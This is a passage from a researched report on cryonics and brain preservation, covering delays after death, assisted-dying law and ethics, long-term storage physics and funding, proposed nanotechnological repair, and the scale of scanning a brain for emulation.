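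Even so, a standby team can't choose how the patient dies. In a natural death the brain may go short of oxygen for hours or days while the patient is still legally alive, as Stephen Coles's did. Many deaths also happen with no team nearby.

A rat study published by the Cryonics Institute in 2013 is discouraging for those patients. Washing out the blood improved later perfusion after up to 50 minutes of warm ischaemia. At 60 minutes or more, the brain froze completely with or without a washout, because too little cryoprotectant had got in. Removing blood and clots first may let the preservative spread more evenly, as *Overcoming Perfusion Impairment in the Ischemic Brain* explains, but the washout has to happen while the vessels are open.

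Probably very few of the people now in storage would pass a tracing test throughout the brain. Many must have brain regions that froze or that no cryoprotectant reached. This damage does not establish information-theoretic death, because a future analyst might work out where swollen or torn fibres had run. But hope for these patients depends on such reconstruction, and the Nectome results, which come from brains fixed after short delays, provide no evidence that it would work.

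### When the law lets a team begin

Preservation would work best if it started before the heart stops. A surgical team could transfer circulation from the heart to a pump without interruption, as in bypass surgery, and the prize-winning animals show how good the result can be. Doing this to a person is illegal everywhere, because the procedure itself would end the patient's life.

Where assisted dying is legal, a patient can schedule their death. Nectome accepts only patients who do this. They must be terminally ill, travel to a centre in Oregon and take the prescribed medication themselves. The team may begin only after someone has declared death. If surgery takes four and a half minutes, as it did in the pig, a twelve-minute limit leaves seven and a half minutes for confirming death and everything else. The patient must receive the anticoagulant earlier, while still alive. In *Physician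 estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, 70.7% of the doctors thought this should be allowed for an imminently dying patient.

In March 2026 Nectome hoped to gain accreditation from the Brain Preservation Foundation and preserve its first clients that year. As of December 2026 there is no confirmed case of a person preserved under the new protocol.

Brain preservation can be delayed even where assisted dying is legal, as a case from Germany shows. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* (German, Grotemeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman in her early fifties with ALS who arranged her own assisted suicide and asked the Erlangen hospital to combine it with organ donation, research and brain preservation. German law treats an assisted suicide as a non-natural death, so the hospital had to wait for the police and the public prosecutor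 to release her body. It could not recover her brain until 20 hours after she died.

The team fixed the woman's brain by soaking it in fixative. Synapses were still visible in a small sample from the back of the brain, but the tissue was full of bubble-like holes. Two of the group's other patients waited more than 24 hours, and their brains had visibly begun to break down. The woman's vital organs went unused because, under German rules, doctors can't take them until at least three hours after circulatory death.

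Most countries that permit organ donation after circulatory death require a much shorter wait, just long enough to rule out the heart restarting on its own. German and colleagues think a similar rule would be enough for preservation. They propose a single hospital unit where a patient could die under legal supervision and then be taken straight to an operating theatre for organ donation, brain preservation or both. Patients could combine the two only if they were having just the brain preserved, since whole-body preservation would rule out donating vital organs.

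A related debate in transplant medicine concerns the dead-donor rule, which forbids taking vital organs from someone who is still alive. *A new proposal for organ donation sparks concern* (Stein, 2026) reports on a proposal to let patients who have chosen euthanasia die through the removal of their organs. If a country accepted this, it would be harder to justify forbidding preservation from beginning before cardiac arrest. The cases still differ, because an organ donor helps other people, while a preserved patient takes part in an experiment on his own behalf.

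### Ethical objections

Many people object to assisted dying because it is meant to cause death. Several philosophers, including David Shaw and Ole Martin Moen, have replied that preservation is different because its purpose is to continue the patient's existence. This argument works best when the preservation procedure itself stops the heart, which is illegal. Under present law, a separate act ends the patient's life before preservation begins, so people who think that act is wrong have little reason to change their minds.

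German and colleagues make a more modest argument that works better. If a competent adult may end her life and have her brain cremated, it is hard to see why she may not have it preserved instead. They apply this to a 2020 ruling in which Germany's constitutional court protected freely made decisions to die, whatever the motive. The argument persuades only those who already accept assisted dying.

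A more practical worry is that preservation gives people a reason to die sooner. Someone with ALS often keeps a clear mind until late in the disease and may lose little by waiting, but someone with dementia could lose, month by month, the memories that preservation is supposed to save. In the Netherlands, a quarter of people who died of ALS between 2012 and 2020 had assisted deaths, and their overall survival was not significantly shorter than that of other ALS patients. But those patients were not considering preservation, and people who are might choose to die earlier.

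German and colleagues suggest that independent clinicians approve the assisted death before any formal evaluation for donation begins, and that patients be free to withdraw from any part of the plan. Preservation could follow the same order, although patients might still think about both decisions at once. Selling preservations in advance makes it harder to keep the decisions separate. Nectome's are transferable, so a son could buy one for his mother, and she might then feel obliged to go through with an assisted death. Staff would need a right to refuse to take part, and public trust in organ donation could suffer if people came to associate it with preservation.

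Consent also depends on what the patient has been told. The Erlangen clinicians offered their patient three choices about her brain without recommending any, and described the recovery of memories or brain function as speculation about the distant future. Nectome tells prospective customers that "we preserve all the information that would be needed for revival". The animal evidence suggests that the brain's wiring remains traceable after a short delay, in the regions examined. A patient who chooses to die sooner because of the company's claim is relying on a theory of memory that nobody has yet confirmed by reading a memory from a preserved brain.

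## Storage for decades or centuries

After preservation, the patient has to wait, perhaps for a century or more. During that time the tissue could change, or the organisation storing it could fail. For a brain in liquid nitrogen, organisational failure is a much greater danger than tissue change.

### How far cold slows decay

Molecules react only when they have enough energy to get over a barrier, called the activation energy. In warm tissue many molecules have that much energy at any moment, and in cold tissue very few do. The Arrhenius equation gives the rate of a reaction, k, at absolute temperature T:

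k = A e^(−E/RT)

Here E is the activation energy, R is the gas constant (8.314 joules per mole per kelvin) and A is a constant for the reaction, which cancels out when we compare two temperatures. If the activation energy is 50 kilojoules per mole, the rate at body temperature (37°C) is about 3 × 10²⁵ times the rate at −196°C. The table shows how long such a reaction would take at each temperature to progress as far as it does in one second at body temperature.

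| Temperature | Equivalent of one second at 37°C |
|---|---|
| 4°C (refrigerator) | 10 seconds |
| −20°C (household freezer) | 80 seconds |
| −79°C (dry ice) | 30 hours |
| −140°C | 5,000 years |
| −196°C (liquid nitrogen) | 10¹⁸ years |

Reactions with lower barriers slow down much less. At 20 kilojoules per mole, one second's worth of reaction would take about 470 years in liquid nitrogen but only eight hours at −140°C. The equation doesn't account for the glass, which slows most reactions further because they require molecules to move towards each other, and molecules in a glass hardly move. Brian Wowk, a physicist at 21st Century Medicine, thinks chemical reactions in the glass can probably be ignored over anything shorter than geological time.

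Background radiation breaks molecules at any temperature, and a stored brain can't repair them. But the dose is small. At roughly a thousandth of a gray per year, a brain stored for a thousand years would receive about half the dose a radiotherapy patient typically receives in one session.

Dry ice is cheap, and teams use it to transport patients, but it isn't cold enough for long-term storage. At −79°C a vitrification solution is still liquid, so ice can form in it and chemical reactions continue.

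### Why vitrified tissue cracks

Tissue keeps shrinking as it cools, but below the glass transition it is too stiff to flow and relieve the strain. The outside nears its final temperature first and almost stops shrinking, while the warmer core is still contracting and pulls away from the outer layer.

Figures in *Systems for Intermediate Temperature Storage for Fracture Reduction and Avoidance* (Wowk, 2011) suggest that cryoprotectant glass cooled to −196°C has little margin before it cracks. The glass shrinks by 40 millionths of its length per degree and breaks at a strain of about 0.3%. Alcor's cryoprotectant, M22, turns to glass at −123°C. Cooling it from there to −196°C shrinks it by 73 × 0.00004, or 0.29%, so a piece held so firmly that it couldn't shrink would be strained almost to its breaking point. Stopping at −140°C would limit the strain to 0.07%.

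In 1983, Alcor examined the bodies of three patients frozen by another facility and found severe cracking. Most of their internal organs had multiple fractures, and one patient's spinal cord had snapped every six centimetres. In 1994, Alcor examined the brain of a woman whom a court had ordered removed from storage and found that it had broken into five major pieces.

Since at least 1995 Alcor has also listened for cracks during cooling, using acoustic sensors placed inside the skull. *Human Cryopreservation Procedures* (de Wolf and Platt, 2019) lists between 1 and 39 apparent fractures in each of 15 patients cooled between 1995 and 2006. In all 15, the first fracture was detected before the brain had cooled to −140°C. The counts may be too high, because Wowk has heard cracking sounds from samples in which nobody later found a fracture.

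Cracks probably destroy little information. The pieces seem to move apart only microscopically while the tissue stays solid, and cracks in bare cryoprotectant are smooth on a scale finer than a wavelength of light. Nobody has specifically studied the crack surfaces in vitrified tissue, though, so it is only an assumption that a future analyst could match the nerve fibres on either side. Warming a cracked brain and restoring its blood supply would not revive it.

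### Storage at −140°C

One remedy is to cool very slowly near the glass transition, so that the whole organ stays at nearly the same temperature as it passes through. 21st Century Medicine cooled a rabbit kidney this way, stored it in liquid nitrogen for two weeks, and transplanted it without any sign of fractures. But a brain and the skull around it shrink by different amounts, and McKenzie and colleagues point out that waiting does not relieve the resulting stress, which grows with further cooling.

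Intermediate temperature storage keeps the patient just below the glass transition, usually at around −140°C. In Wowk's design, an insulated metal chamber sits in the cold vapour above a pool of liquid nitrogen. A small electric heater warms the chamber to the chosen temperature, so it gets colder if the power fails.

Alcor has had a unit for 14 heads since 2008. It costs about as much as one of Alcor's standard vessels but holds a third as many heads and uses nitrogen twice as fast, so Wowk estimates that storage costs at least three times as much overall. The unit holds only enough nitrogen to stay at −140°C for about five days, while a standard vessel holds enough for weeks. Once the nitrogen runs out, the chamber warms by about 1°C an hour, so M22 would stop being a glass after about 17 hours.

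Ice crystals a few nanometres wide can also form near the glass transition and grow during rewarming. In some studies they kept forming down to 20 degrees below the transition, which for M22 would be −143°C. McKenzie and colleagues say nobody knows whether this process would continue for centuries or level off.

Attempts to avoid cracks altogether have failed. In 2002 Alcor put a patient with unusually good cryoprotection into a special freezer and cooled the brain slowly towards −140°C. The brain still cracked, and Alcor moved the patient into liquid nitrogen the next year. De Wolf and Platt therefore call the method fracture reduction, and concede that they don't know whether reducing the number of cracks from 20 to 10 would make any difference to a future repair.

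Tomorrow.bio is now trying the method on a larger scale. According to Cryonics Society's *TODAY* (2026), a system large enough for a whole body arrived at the European Biostasis Foundation in Switzerland in August 2026, and the company presented it in a livestream on 7 September. The company was still testing the system and did not yet use it routinely for patients.

Intermediate storage seems to offer only a modest benefit to people preserved with present methods. Their brains will need molecular repair whether or not they crack, and the smaller reserve of nitrogen makes them more dependent on attentive staff. Intermediate storage matters more for organs and for any future brain preserved well enough to be rewarmed directly.

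McKenzie and colleagues suggest that brains preserved by aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation could instead be stored a few degrees above the glass transition, where the solution is still just soft enough to relieve stress. Cracking might then be completely avoidable. Molecules would still move slightly, but this should do little harm because the fixative has disabled the enzymes.

### Fixed brains in a refrigerator

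Sparks Brain Preservation avoids cracking by keeping its fixed brains in refrigerated fluid. For an extra $8,000, it will soak a brain in cryoprotectant for months and then store it in liquid nitrogen, but it considers the result probably slightly worse because of "inevitable cracking".

Refrigerated storage depends almost entirely on the fixative, because the cold provides very little protection. By the same Arrhenius calculation, a century at 4°C allows as much reaction as ten years at body temperature, and an unfixed brain would decompose well within that time. Brain banks have kept cells recognisable in fluid for decades, although some proteins seem to change and many lipids can move out of place. McKenzie and colleagues consider it far from guaranteed that fluid storage can preserve molecules and cell structures for centuries.

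One proposal is accelerated ageing, in which researchers would warm fixed brains to speed up slow changes. The results are hard to convert into years of storage because the conversion depends on the harmful reaction's activation energy. If that is 50 kilojoules per mole, a century in the refrigerator corresponds to about two and a half years at 60°C; if it is 100, a century corresponds to 25 days. Aurelia Song's stress test, in which half a rat brain spent a night in an oven at 60°C, might therefore be equivalent to three weeks of refrigeration or to two years. Researchers would need to test at several temperatures to find out which reactions matter and how much heat accelerates each one.

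Fluid storage has one clear advantage in that a lapse in care is much less urgent. A vitrified brain left at room temperature for a month would rot, but a fixed brain would age only as much as it would in about three months of refrigeration, because the 50-kilojoule reaction runs only about three times as fast at 20°C as in the refrigerator.

### When the money ran out

In the 1970s the Cryonics Society of California kept some of the first cryonics patients in an underground vault at a cemetery in Chatsworth, Los Angeles. Its president, Robert Nelson, who ran a television repair business, had shown drawings at conferences of a storage facility that did not exist. The society could not keep up the supply of liquid nitrogen, and nine bodies thawed and decomposed.

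In those years, living relatives often paid for storage in instalments. According to Alcor, the system "simply did not work", and other organisations lost a number of patients because of it. If a relative died, ran short of money or lost interest, someone still had to buy nitrogen. James Bedford, whom Nelson had helped to freeze, was luckier. He had left a bequest, some of which probably paid for his storage. His family took charge of him in 1977 and kept him cold until he went to Alcor five years later.

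Alcor now requires the full sum within days of legal death and invests part of it to pay for storage. Until the 1990s Alcor kept the storage money in its general accounts, where anyone who sued Alcor might have won it and managers might have spent it in a bad year. Alcor moved the money into a separate trust in 1997 and made the trust irrevocable in 1999. Dead people can't be beneficiaries, so Alcor itself is the beneficiary, and the trust agreement describes the patients as "long-term research specimens".

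In 2018 Alcor transferred more than $12 million to a second trust with its own tax status, to better protect the money from lawsuits. Each trust has five unpaid trustees, all of them Alcor members, and three of the five should normally have a relative or partner in storage, which gives them a strong personal reason to protect the fund. However, three trustees of the second trust must also be Alcor directors, so the trust protects the money better from Alcor's creditors than from bad judgement by Alcor's board.

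In 1994, Alcor examined the brain of a woman whose husband had arranged her preservation. A trust would not have saved her, because a court overturned the arrangement after a family dispute.

### Vessels that need no electricity

Storage vessels have improved too. Early tanks lay on their sides with their lids welded shut, so removing a patient meant cutting the tank open. Alcor's standard vessel stands upright and works like a large vacuum flask, with 70 layers of reflective film in the gap between its steel walls. It holds four whole bodies and five heads and loses about 12 litres of nitrogen a day. It needs no power, and the patients stay submerged for at least 30 days without a refill. Staff store bodies head down so that the brain would be the last part to warm.

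The Cryonics Institute uses cheaper fibreglass vessels, whose thick walls contain a porous volcanic mineral. Staff have to pump air out of the walls every couple of months, but the walls still insulate fairly well if the vacuum fails. Fast Forward's *Berlin Startup Offers Afterlife Ticket with Cryogenic Preservation* reports that the ordinary vessels at the foundation in Switzerland are steel and also need no electricity, and that the site has a low risk of earthquakes and floods.

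By the end of 2017, neither Alcor nor the Cryonics Institute had reported the failure of a vessel holding patients. Alcor's engineer, Hugh Hixon, estimated that the nitrogen in a failed vessel would take 12 hours to boil away and that staff could move the patients in 30 minutes. His estimate assumes that staff are present and a spare vessel is ready. All these facilities depend on nitrogen deliveries, since making nitrogen on site would cost several times as much.

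### Annual costs and reserves

Liquid nitrogen is cheap, at 10 to 20 cents a litre in bulk in 2017. Each whole body in a full standard vessel at Alcor accounted for about three litres a day, or $110 to $220 a year. The Cryonics Institute put its own figure below $100 a year. These figures exclude rent, staff and replacement equipment.

ProPublica's *Alcor Care Tr Supporting Organization*, which summarises tax filings, shows that Alcor's second trust held $23 million in 2023. That is about $93,000 for each of the 248 patients in Alcor's care in early 2025. If the trustees withdrew 2% a year, they would have about $1,850 per patient, roughly ten times the cost of the nitrogen. The Cryonics Institute charges lifetime members $28,000. Even if it invested the whole fee, withdrawing 2% a year would provide only $560 per patient.

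However large such a fund is, it can last indefinitely only if its investments grow faster than storage costs. If storing a patient costs c a year, investments return r after inflation, and storage costs rise g faster than inflation, the fund needs c/(r − g) per patient. At $2,000 a year and a 3% return, that is about $67,000 if costs only keep pace with inflation, and $100,000 if they rise one percentage point faster. Alcor also hopes the money will eventually pay for revival, according to Cryonics Archive.

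Investments can also lose value, and the second trust's account shrank by 13% during 2022, when more than half of it was in shares. The trusts need a functioning organisation to do the work they pay for, and Alcor ran a deficit of $893,200 in 2024 on expenses of $4.9 million, according to Impala's *ALCOR LIFE EXTENSION FOUNDATION*. Alcor can afford that for some years because it had assets of $28.4 million, and Grantable's *Alcor Endowment Trust Supporting* lists a further $11.1 million in a separate endowment.

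In a 2025 survey of 22 practitioners by McKenzie and colleagues, the three causes of failure identified as most likely all concerned getting patients preserved well and in time, rather than storage. That seems right for the next few decades, but over longer periods even a small annual risk matters a great deal. An organisation with a 0.5% chance of collapse each year has a 61% chance of lasting a century and a 37% chance of lasting two. If it collapses, its patients need not be lost if another organisation takes them in. When the founder of CryoSpan, a Californian storage company, left the business in 1999, its patients went to other providers. Alcor had already moved its own patients from California to Arizona on a flatbed truck, in vessels full of nitrogen.

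## Reviving the original brain by repair

Good storage keeps patients as they were when they entered it, including their injuries. Their brains went without blood for minutes or hours, and then cryoprotectant poisoned and shrank the tissue. Deep cooling probably cracked it, and any fixative cross-linked its proteins. Whoever revives these patients will also have to cure what killed them, treat their ageing, and supply a body for anyone who stored only a head or a brain.

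Many of the brains contain ice as well. Mike Darwin cites Alcor's review of its cases from 2000 to 2020, in which about 23% of patients received no cryoprotectant, 31% received too little, and 43% reached the concentration thought necessary for vitrification. Growing ice crystals squeeze whatever lies between them. In experiments on non-living materials, researchers estimated pressures of about 1,000 atmospheres at −15°C and 3,500 at −60°C.

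Brain tissue that has been frozen and thawed can look like debris under the microscope. But when Gregory Fahy froze rabbit cortex with some cryoprotectant and examined it without thawing it, the tissue looked stretched and compressed rather than torn. The images weren't sharp enough to show whether the synapses had survived, but some of the damage may come from thawing, which is a reason to begin repairs while the brain is still cold.

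### Warming the brain and treating it

The least ambitious plan is to warm the patient, wash out the cryoprotectant and rely on a much improved form of today's medicine. This would not require molecular machines, but it would work only if the brain were already nearly able to recover by itself.

Brains can survive some of these injuries when they occur separately. Ralph Merkle's "The Molecular Repair of the Brain", published in the magazine *Cryonics* (1994), describes an experiment on 143 cats whose brains went without blood for an hour at normal temperature. Half regained substantial electrical activity, and one lived for a year with only minor neurological problems. In the 1950s, hamsters recovered after more than half the water in their brains had turned to ice at −1°C.

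A cryonics patient has suffered several injuries together, at far lower temperatures. In a foreword reprinted in *Cryonics* (2022), Fahy mentions the hamsters and concedes that a brain or whole mammal preserved by today's methods would not be expected to recover on its own, even under good conditions.

This plan therefore suits future patients better than present ones. Most practitioners in McKenzie and colleagues' 2025 survey thought that provably reversible preservation of a whole mammal was decades away, and that the same for humans would come later, if ever.

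### Repairing the brain in place

The more powerful proposals depend on molecular nanotechnology. In *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines*, a talk at a life-extension festival, Drexler (1985) proposed machines that could identify a cell's molecules, work out which structures they belonged to, and repair them. He gave the example, quoted by the Foresight Institute, that a structure containing the protein tubulin is a microtubule, part of the cell's internal scaffolding.

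Robert Freitas, who has spent decades designing medical nanorobots on paper, has written the most detailed plan. His 700-page book *Cryostasis Revival* (2022) expands on the short outline in *A Cryopreservation Revival Scenario Using Molecular Nanotechnology* (Merkle and Freitas, 2008). His preferred method, which he calls "conventional cell repair", has 15 steps, which this report condenses to six.

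1. While the patient is still at −196°C, machines map the blood vessels and tunnel through the ice or glass inside them, down to the capillaries.
2. The machines line the cleared vessels with a "vasculoid", a thin layer of machinery that moves devices and materials around. It brings them within about 20 microns of any point in the brain.
3. Sensors on this lining scan the surrounding tissue in three dimensions, picking out features down to 100 nanometres. A computer outside the body turns the scan into a repair plan.
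4. The operators warm the patient rapidly to between −50°C and 0°C. As the tissue softens, the lining contracts and pulls the faces of each crack together.
5. Within about an hour, probes pump out the fuels and other reactive molecules, so that the cells can't deteriorate while they wait.
6. Devices reseal membranes, put back water, and repair or replace cells. The operators then warm the body to 37°C, restore the missing molecules, withdraw the lining and restart the heart.

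Freitas estimates that the procedure would take 512 days for a whole body and 66 days for a head. The times would fall to 244 and 46 days if the machines replaced damaged cells outright and the body could tolerate 300 watts of waste heat instead of 100. At first the machines would repair only lethal damage. Freitas would leave rejuvenation until the patient was awake and could consent to it.

The method assumes a thoroughly vitrified patient, which seems to rule out more than half of Alcor's cases from 2000 to 2020. Darwin objects more generally that cryonics supporters tend to picture cells as little machines with rigid parts, when they behave more like soap bubbles. If he is right, the most dangerous time is just after the tissue softens, when torn membranes can move before the devices have resealed them.

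### Whether 100 nanometres is fine enough

Freitas argues that almost all the important features of dendrites and synapses are larger than 100 nanometres. He expects a computer to infer many of the smaller parts from the patient's DNA, the pattern of connections, and general knowledge of cells.

A scan at 100 nanometres might detect most of the synapses without showing which neurons they joined, because the thinnest nerve fibres are only about 100 nanometres wide. Hayworth used far finer images to follow these fibres in the prize-winning brains. Shrinkage makes them harder to follow. If a brain has shrunk evenly to half its volume, a 100-nanometre fibre is now about 79 nanometres wide.

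The sensors would also have to detect such details through up to 20 microns of solid tissue. The most relevant recent progress is in X-ray imaging. Darwin cites a 2025 paper by Bosch and colleagues, who resolved the fine structure of brain tissue without slicing it. But this imaging relies on a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building, and nobody knows whether it could distinguish membranes that ice has crushed together. Sensors small enough to fit in a capillary are still hypothetical.

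Freitas has another reason to think a coarse scan would be enough. In 1986 Thomas Landauer of Bell Labs estimated how much people learn and forget, which gave a lifetime total of roughly 2 × 10⁹ bits, or about 400 books. The human cortex has about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, or 100,000 for every bit. Freitas concludes that randomly misrepairing thousands of synapses would be very unlikely to destroy even one bit of memory.

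That conclusion is too strong. Freitas accepts that many synapses have nothing to do with long-term memory, and an average doesn't show how many synapses hold a particular memory. Damage from ice or blocked vessels can also ruin a whole region, so it isn't random.

His evidence from living brains is better. A synapse replaces half its protein molecules every two to five days, yet memories last for decades. The individual molecules therefore can't matter much, as long as the pattern survives.

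### Taking the brain apart

Freitas proposes completely rebuilding the brain if it is badly damaged or if details smaller than 100 nanometres turn out to matter. Merkle worked out a version of this years earlier in *The technical feasibility of cryonics* (1992) and the longer article of 1994.

In Merkle's version, machines repeatedly halve the frozen brain until the pieces are small enough for molecular tools to handle. He imagines eight sizes of mechanical arm, from one metre down to 100 nanometres. The smallest machines record the type, position and orientation of every large molecule, then store it. A computer then works out how the molecules were arranged when the brain was healthy.

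Finally, the machines rebuild the brain molecule by molecule at low temperature. They can put the right amount of cryoprotectant in each place so that the finished brain survives warming. They can also reuse the original atoms for anyone who wants to keep them.

Merkle estimated how many machines this would take.

| Input | Merkle's value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins in the brain | 1.2 × 10²¹ | the brain's known composition |
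| Lipids in the brain | 2 × 10²³ | the brain's known composition |
| Time per protein | 100 seconds | ten times as long as a cell takes to build one |
| Time per lipid | 1 second | scaled down, because a lipid weighs a hundredth as much |
| Time for the whole job | 10⁸ seconds (about three years) | his choice |
| Mass of one machine | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ atomic mass units | designs that nobody has built |

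The proteins need 1.2 × 10²¹ × 100 = 1.2 × 10²³ machine-seconds and the lipids need 2 × 10²³, for a total of 3.2 × 10²³. Finishing in 10⁸ seconds would take 3.2 × 10¹⁵ machines, which would together weigh between 5 and 53 grams, compared with about 1,400 grams for a brain.

The molecule counts and the speed at which cells build proteins are based on measurements, but the tenfold allowance for analysing, repairing and moving each protein is a guess. The time per lipid is even less certain, because finding and gripping a small molecule may take as long as finding and gripping a large one. If each lipid also took 100 seconds, the total would rise about 63-fold, and the machines would weigh between 0.3 and 3.3 kilograms.

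That might be too much to fit inside a brain, but in this method the machines work outside it. Merkle points out that even 530 kilograms of them would make little practical difference, so large errors in the estimate's inputs would matter little. But the estimate only shows how many machines the job would need if they worked, not that anyone can build one.

Merkle's figures for computing are harder to check. He allows 10¹⁵ joules, roughly what a large power station generates in 12 days. At 10⁻²² joules per logic operation, that is enough for 10³⁷ operations, or 5 × 10¹³ for each lipid molecule. The energy per operation is a cautious version of Drexler's figure for a mechanical computer that has not been built. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so fewer than one operation in 30 could erase a bit.

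Merkle also started from the amount of energy he thought affordable, so his result, 10³⁷, is the amount of computing that would be available. Nobody knows how much the task would need.

Freitas goes further and proposes taking the patient apart atom by atom. In the cheaper form, machines would record and discard each atom, then build a corrected copy of the body. In the other, they would dismantle and reassemble the original one slice at a time, so that nearly all of it is intact at any moment. Each slice is 200 nanometres thick and would take about ten seconds. A two-metre body contains ten million such slices, so the scan would take about 39 months, and the repairs would require a second pass. The ten-second figure is an assumption about machines that don't exist.

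A full rebuild would make most kinds of damage irrelevant, as long as one could still work out from the brain where everything belonged. Machines that could replace any molecule wouldn't need to reverse cross-links or detoxify cells, and they could treat a crack like any other cut. Merkle thought in 1994 that chemically fixing the brain before freezing it could offer significant advantages, provided the fixative didn't block the blood vessels.

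### Replacement bodies

Freitas's estimate of 66 days for a head doesn't include printing or growing a headless body and attaching it. Making the body should be easier than repairing the brain in one respect, because the patient's DNA and ordinary human anatomy specify most of what a body needs, and a new liver doesn't have to preserve any memories. A society that could rebuild a brain molecule by molecule could presumably build a body too.

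With less advanced technology, joining the head to a new body would be a serious problem. In 1970 the American surgeon Robert White transplanted a monkey's head onto another monkey's body. The animal woke and could see, but White couldn't reconnect the spinal cord, so it was paralysed from the neck down, and it died within days. A patient whose brain alone was preserved would also need new eyes and ears, with every nerve connected correctly. Even then, the patient might have to relearn how to walk, because the brain learned to control a different body.

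### Could anyone build the machines?

Nobody has built a machine that could do any of this, and some chemists have argued that nobody ever will. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, made the best-known case in *Scientific American* in 2001. He argued that a chemical reaction involves many neighbouring atoms, and that a machine controlling all of them would need more fingers than could fit in the space. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would stick to whatever they held.

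Drexler replied that his machines would have no such fingers. An arm would hold a reactive molecule against a chosen spot, where it would react by ordinary chemistry, much as in an enzyme. Smalley answered that enzymes need water, and that a machine working in water couldn't make the stiff, diamond-like parts in Drexler's designs.

Freitas considers these objections refuted. In 2003, researchers used the tip of an atomic force microscope to remove chosen atoms from a crystal surface and put atoms back, using mechanical force alone. Other teams have since done similar work with several elements. Freitas and Merkle also published a set of reactions for building small diamond-like structures, which they checked with 100,000 hours of computer simulation.

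The experiments show that atoms needn't stick permanently to the tool. But moving single atoms on a clean crystal with a laboratory microscope is much easier than sending 10¹⁵ independent machines into a frozen mixture of proteins, fats and cryoprotectant. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of molecular manufacturing.

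Drexler himself warned that assemblers, the general-purpose building machines he proposed, "will not be able to build everything that could exist" (quoted in Freitas and Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004).

Living cells are the best argument that molecular machines are possible, and Freitas relies on them heavily. But cells work in warm water, while his machines have to start in a solid at −196°C. Designed proteins have the same limit as cells, although protein design is the branch of molecular engineering that has advanced most. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer. Such proteins could not tunnel through a frozen capillary, but after the tissue has thawed they might contribute to the kind of repair device that *Cell Repair Technology* imagines, which resembles an artificial microorganism.

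Merkle mainly replies that no known law of physics forbids the machines and that patients can wait. This is a fair answer to anyone who calls repair impossible, but it doesn't justify Freitas's claim that medical nanorobots are only a matter of "when, and not if", because many things that physics allows are never built. Foresight Institute's *medical cryostasis* quotes a more careful passage from Freitas's textbook *Nanomedicine*, where he acknowledges that nobody today can prove whether medicine in 100 years will be able to reverse freezing injury.

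Repair also depends on someone wanting the machines enough to develop them. In *Revival of Alcor Patients* (2018), Merkle expects the cryonics community will have to play a major role in developing robots that work in frozen tissue. Freitas offers no other method if diamond-like nanorobots prove infeasible.

### Filling the gaps

Even perfect repair machines could put a brain back together wrongly. Suppose a torn fibre could have joined either of two neurons, and the computer guiding the repair chooses the likelier one. If it is right 90% of the time, a thousand such breaks will leave about a hundred false connections. Where no evidence remains, the computer can only fill the gap with what is typical of human brains. The patient might then wake up and seem healthy, but remember things that never happened.

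Merkle answers partly that the computer could examine the evidence very thoroughly. He estimates that 10³⁷ operations would be equivalent to assigning each 5-micron cube of the brain its own human analyst for three years. That would help if the evidence were hard to interpret, but, as his own definition of death implies, no amount of analysis can recover information that has been lost.

Freitas proposes testing the whole procedure on animals first. Researchers could teach rats a maze, or teach a dog the names of 200 objects, then preserve and revive the animals and see what they remembered. Later tests would use apes that had learned some language and could answer questions about themselves. These tests would reveal whether a method scrambled memories, at least in animals preserved as well as those tested.

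Many patients are in much worse condition than that. *“Realistic” Scenario for Nanotechnological Repair of the Frozen Human Brain*, published by Alcor in 1991, deliberately leaves out damage after death, injury in transport and blocked circulation. To learn whether repair would work for such patients, researchers would have to preserve some trained animals equally badly. They could also program the computer to leave a gap wherever the evidence was weak, so that a patient would wake with missing memories rather than invented ones.

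## Scanning the brain and running it as an emulation

A future team that couldn't repair a brain might still scan it, build a whole brain emulation from the scan, and connect this computer model to a robotic or simulated body. The practitioners McKenzie and colleagues surveyed in 2025 thought researchers would probably develop emulation before any other form of revival, though they disagreed about whether it would really revive anyone. Emulation doesn't require machines that can work inside frozen tissue, but scanning destroys the brain.

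*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which only has to produce the right outputs, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes as the original brain, at some chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentioned, it would probably make something up. An emulation would have the memory, or report that it didn't.

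Nobody has yet made a faithful emulation of any animal. The table shows how far researchers have got.

| Animal | Neurons | Largest map showing synapses | Most advanced models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | whole nervous system, in several individuals | crawling and simple responses to cues |
| Fruit fly | 166,000 | whole brain and nerve cord | circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, corrections under way | eye movements, turning to follow moving scenery |
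| Mouse | 70 million | one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | patches of cortex, with much of the wiring filled in by rule |
| Human | 86 billion | one cubic millimetre, under a millionth of the brain | very large simplified networks, not based on any one person |

### Cutting and imaging

To map synapses, researchers usually fix a brain, stain it with heavy metals, slice it and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues did this with slightly less than a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025). A machine took 12 days to cut it into 27,972 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick, while people worked in shifts around the clock so they could stop it if something went wrong. Five electron microscopes then ran for about six months and produced 2 petabytes of images (2 × 10¹⁵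 bytes).

A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. Suppose a scanner divides it into voxels, small cubes 8 nanometres on a side, the finer of the two resolutions Kenneth Hayworth used for the prize-winning brains. Each voxel has a volume of 8³ = 512 cubic nanometres. A cubic millimetre is 10¹⁸ cubic nanometres, so it holds 1.95 × 10¹⁵ voxels, and the whole brain holds about 2.3 × 10²¹. At one byte per voxel, the scan would take up 2.3 zettabytes, more than a million times the size of the mouse dataset.

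Zanichelli and colleagues mention compression methods that shrink such images up to 128-fold, which would reduce 2.3 zettabytes to about 18 exabytes, or 9,000 times the size of the mouse dataset. A team could also discard the images of each region after tracing it, but then it couldn't use better software to correct mistakes later.

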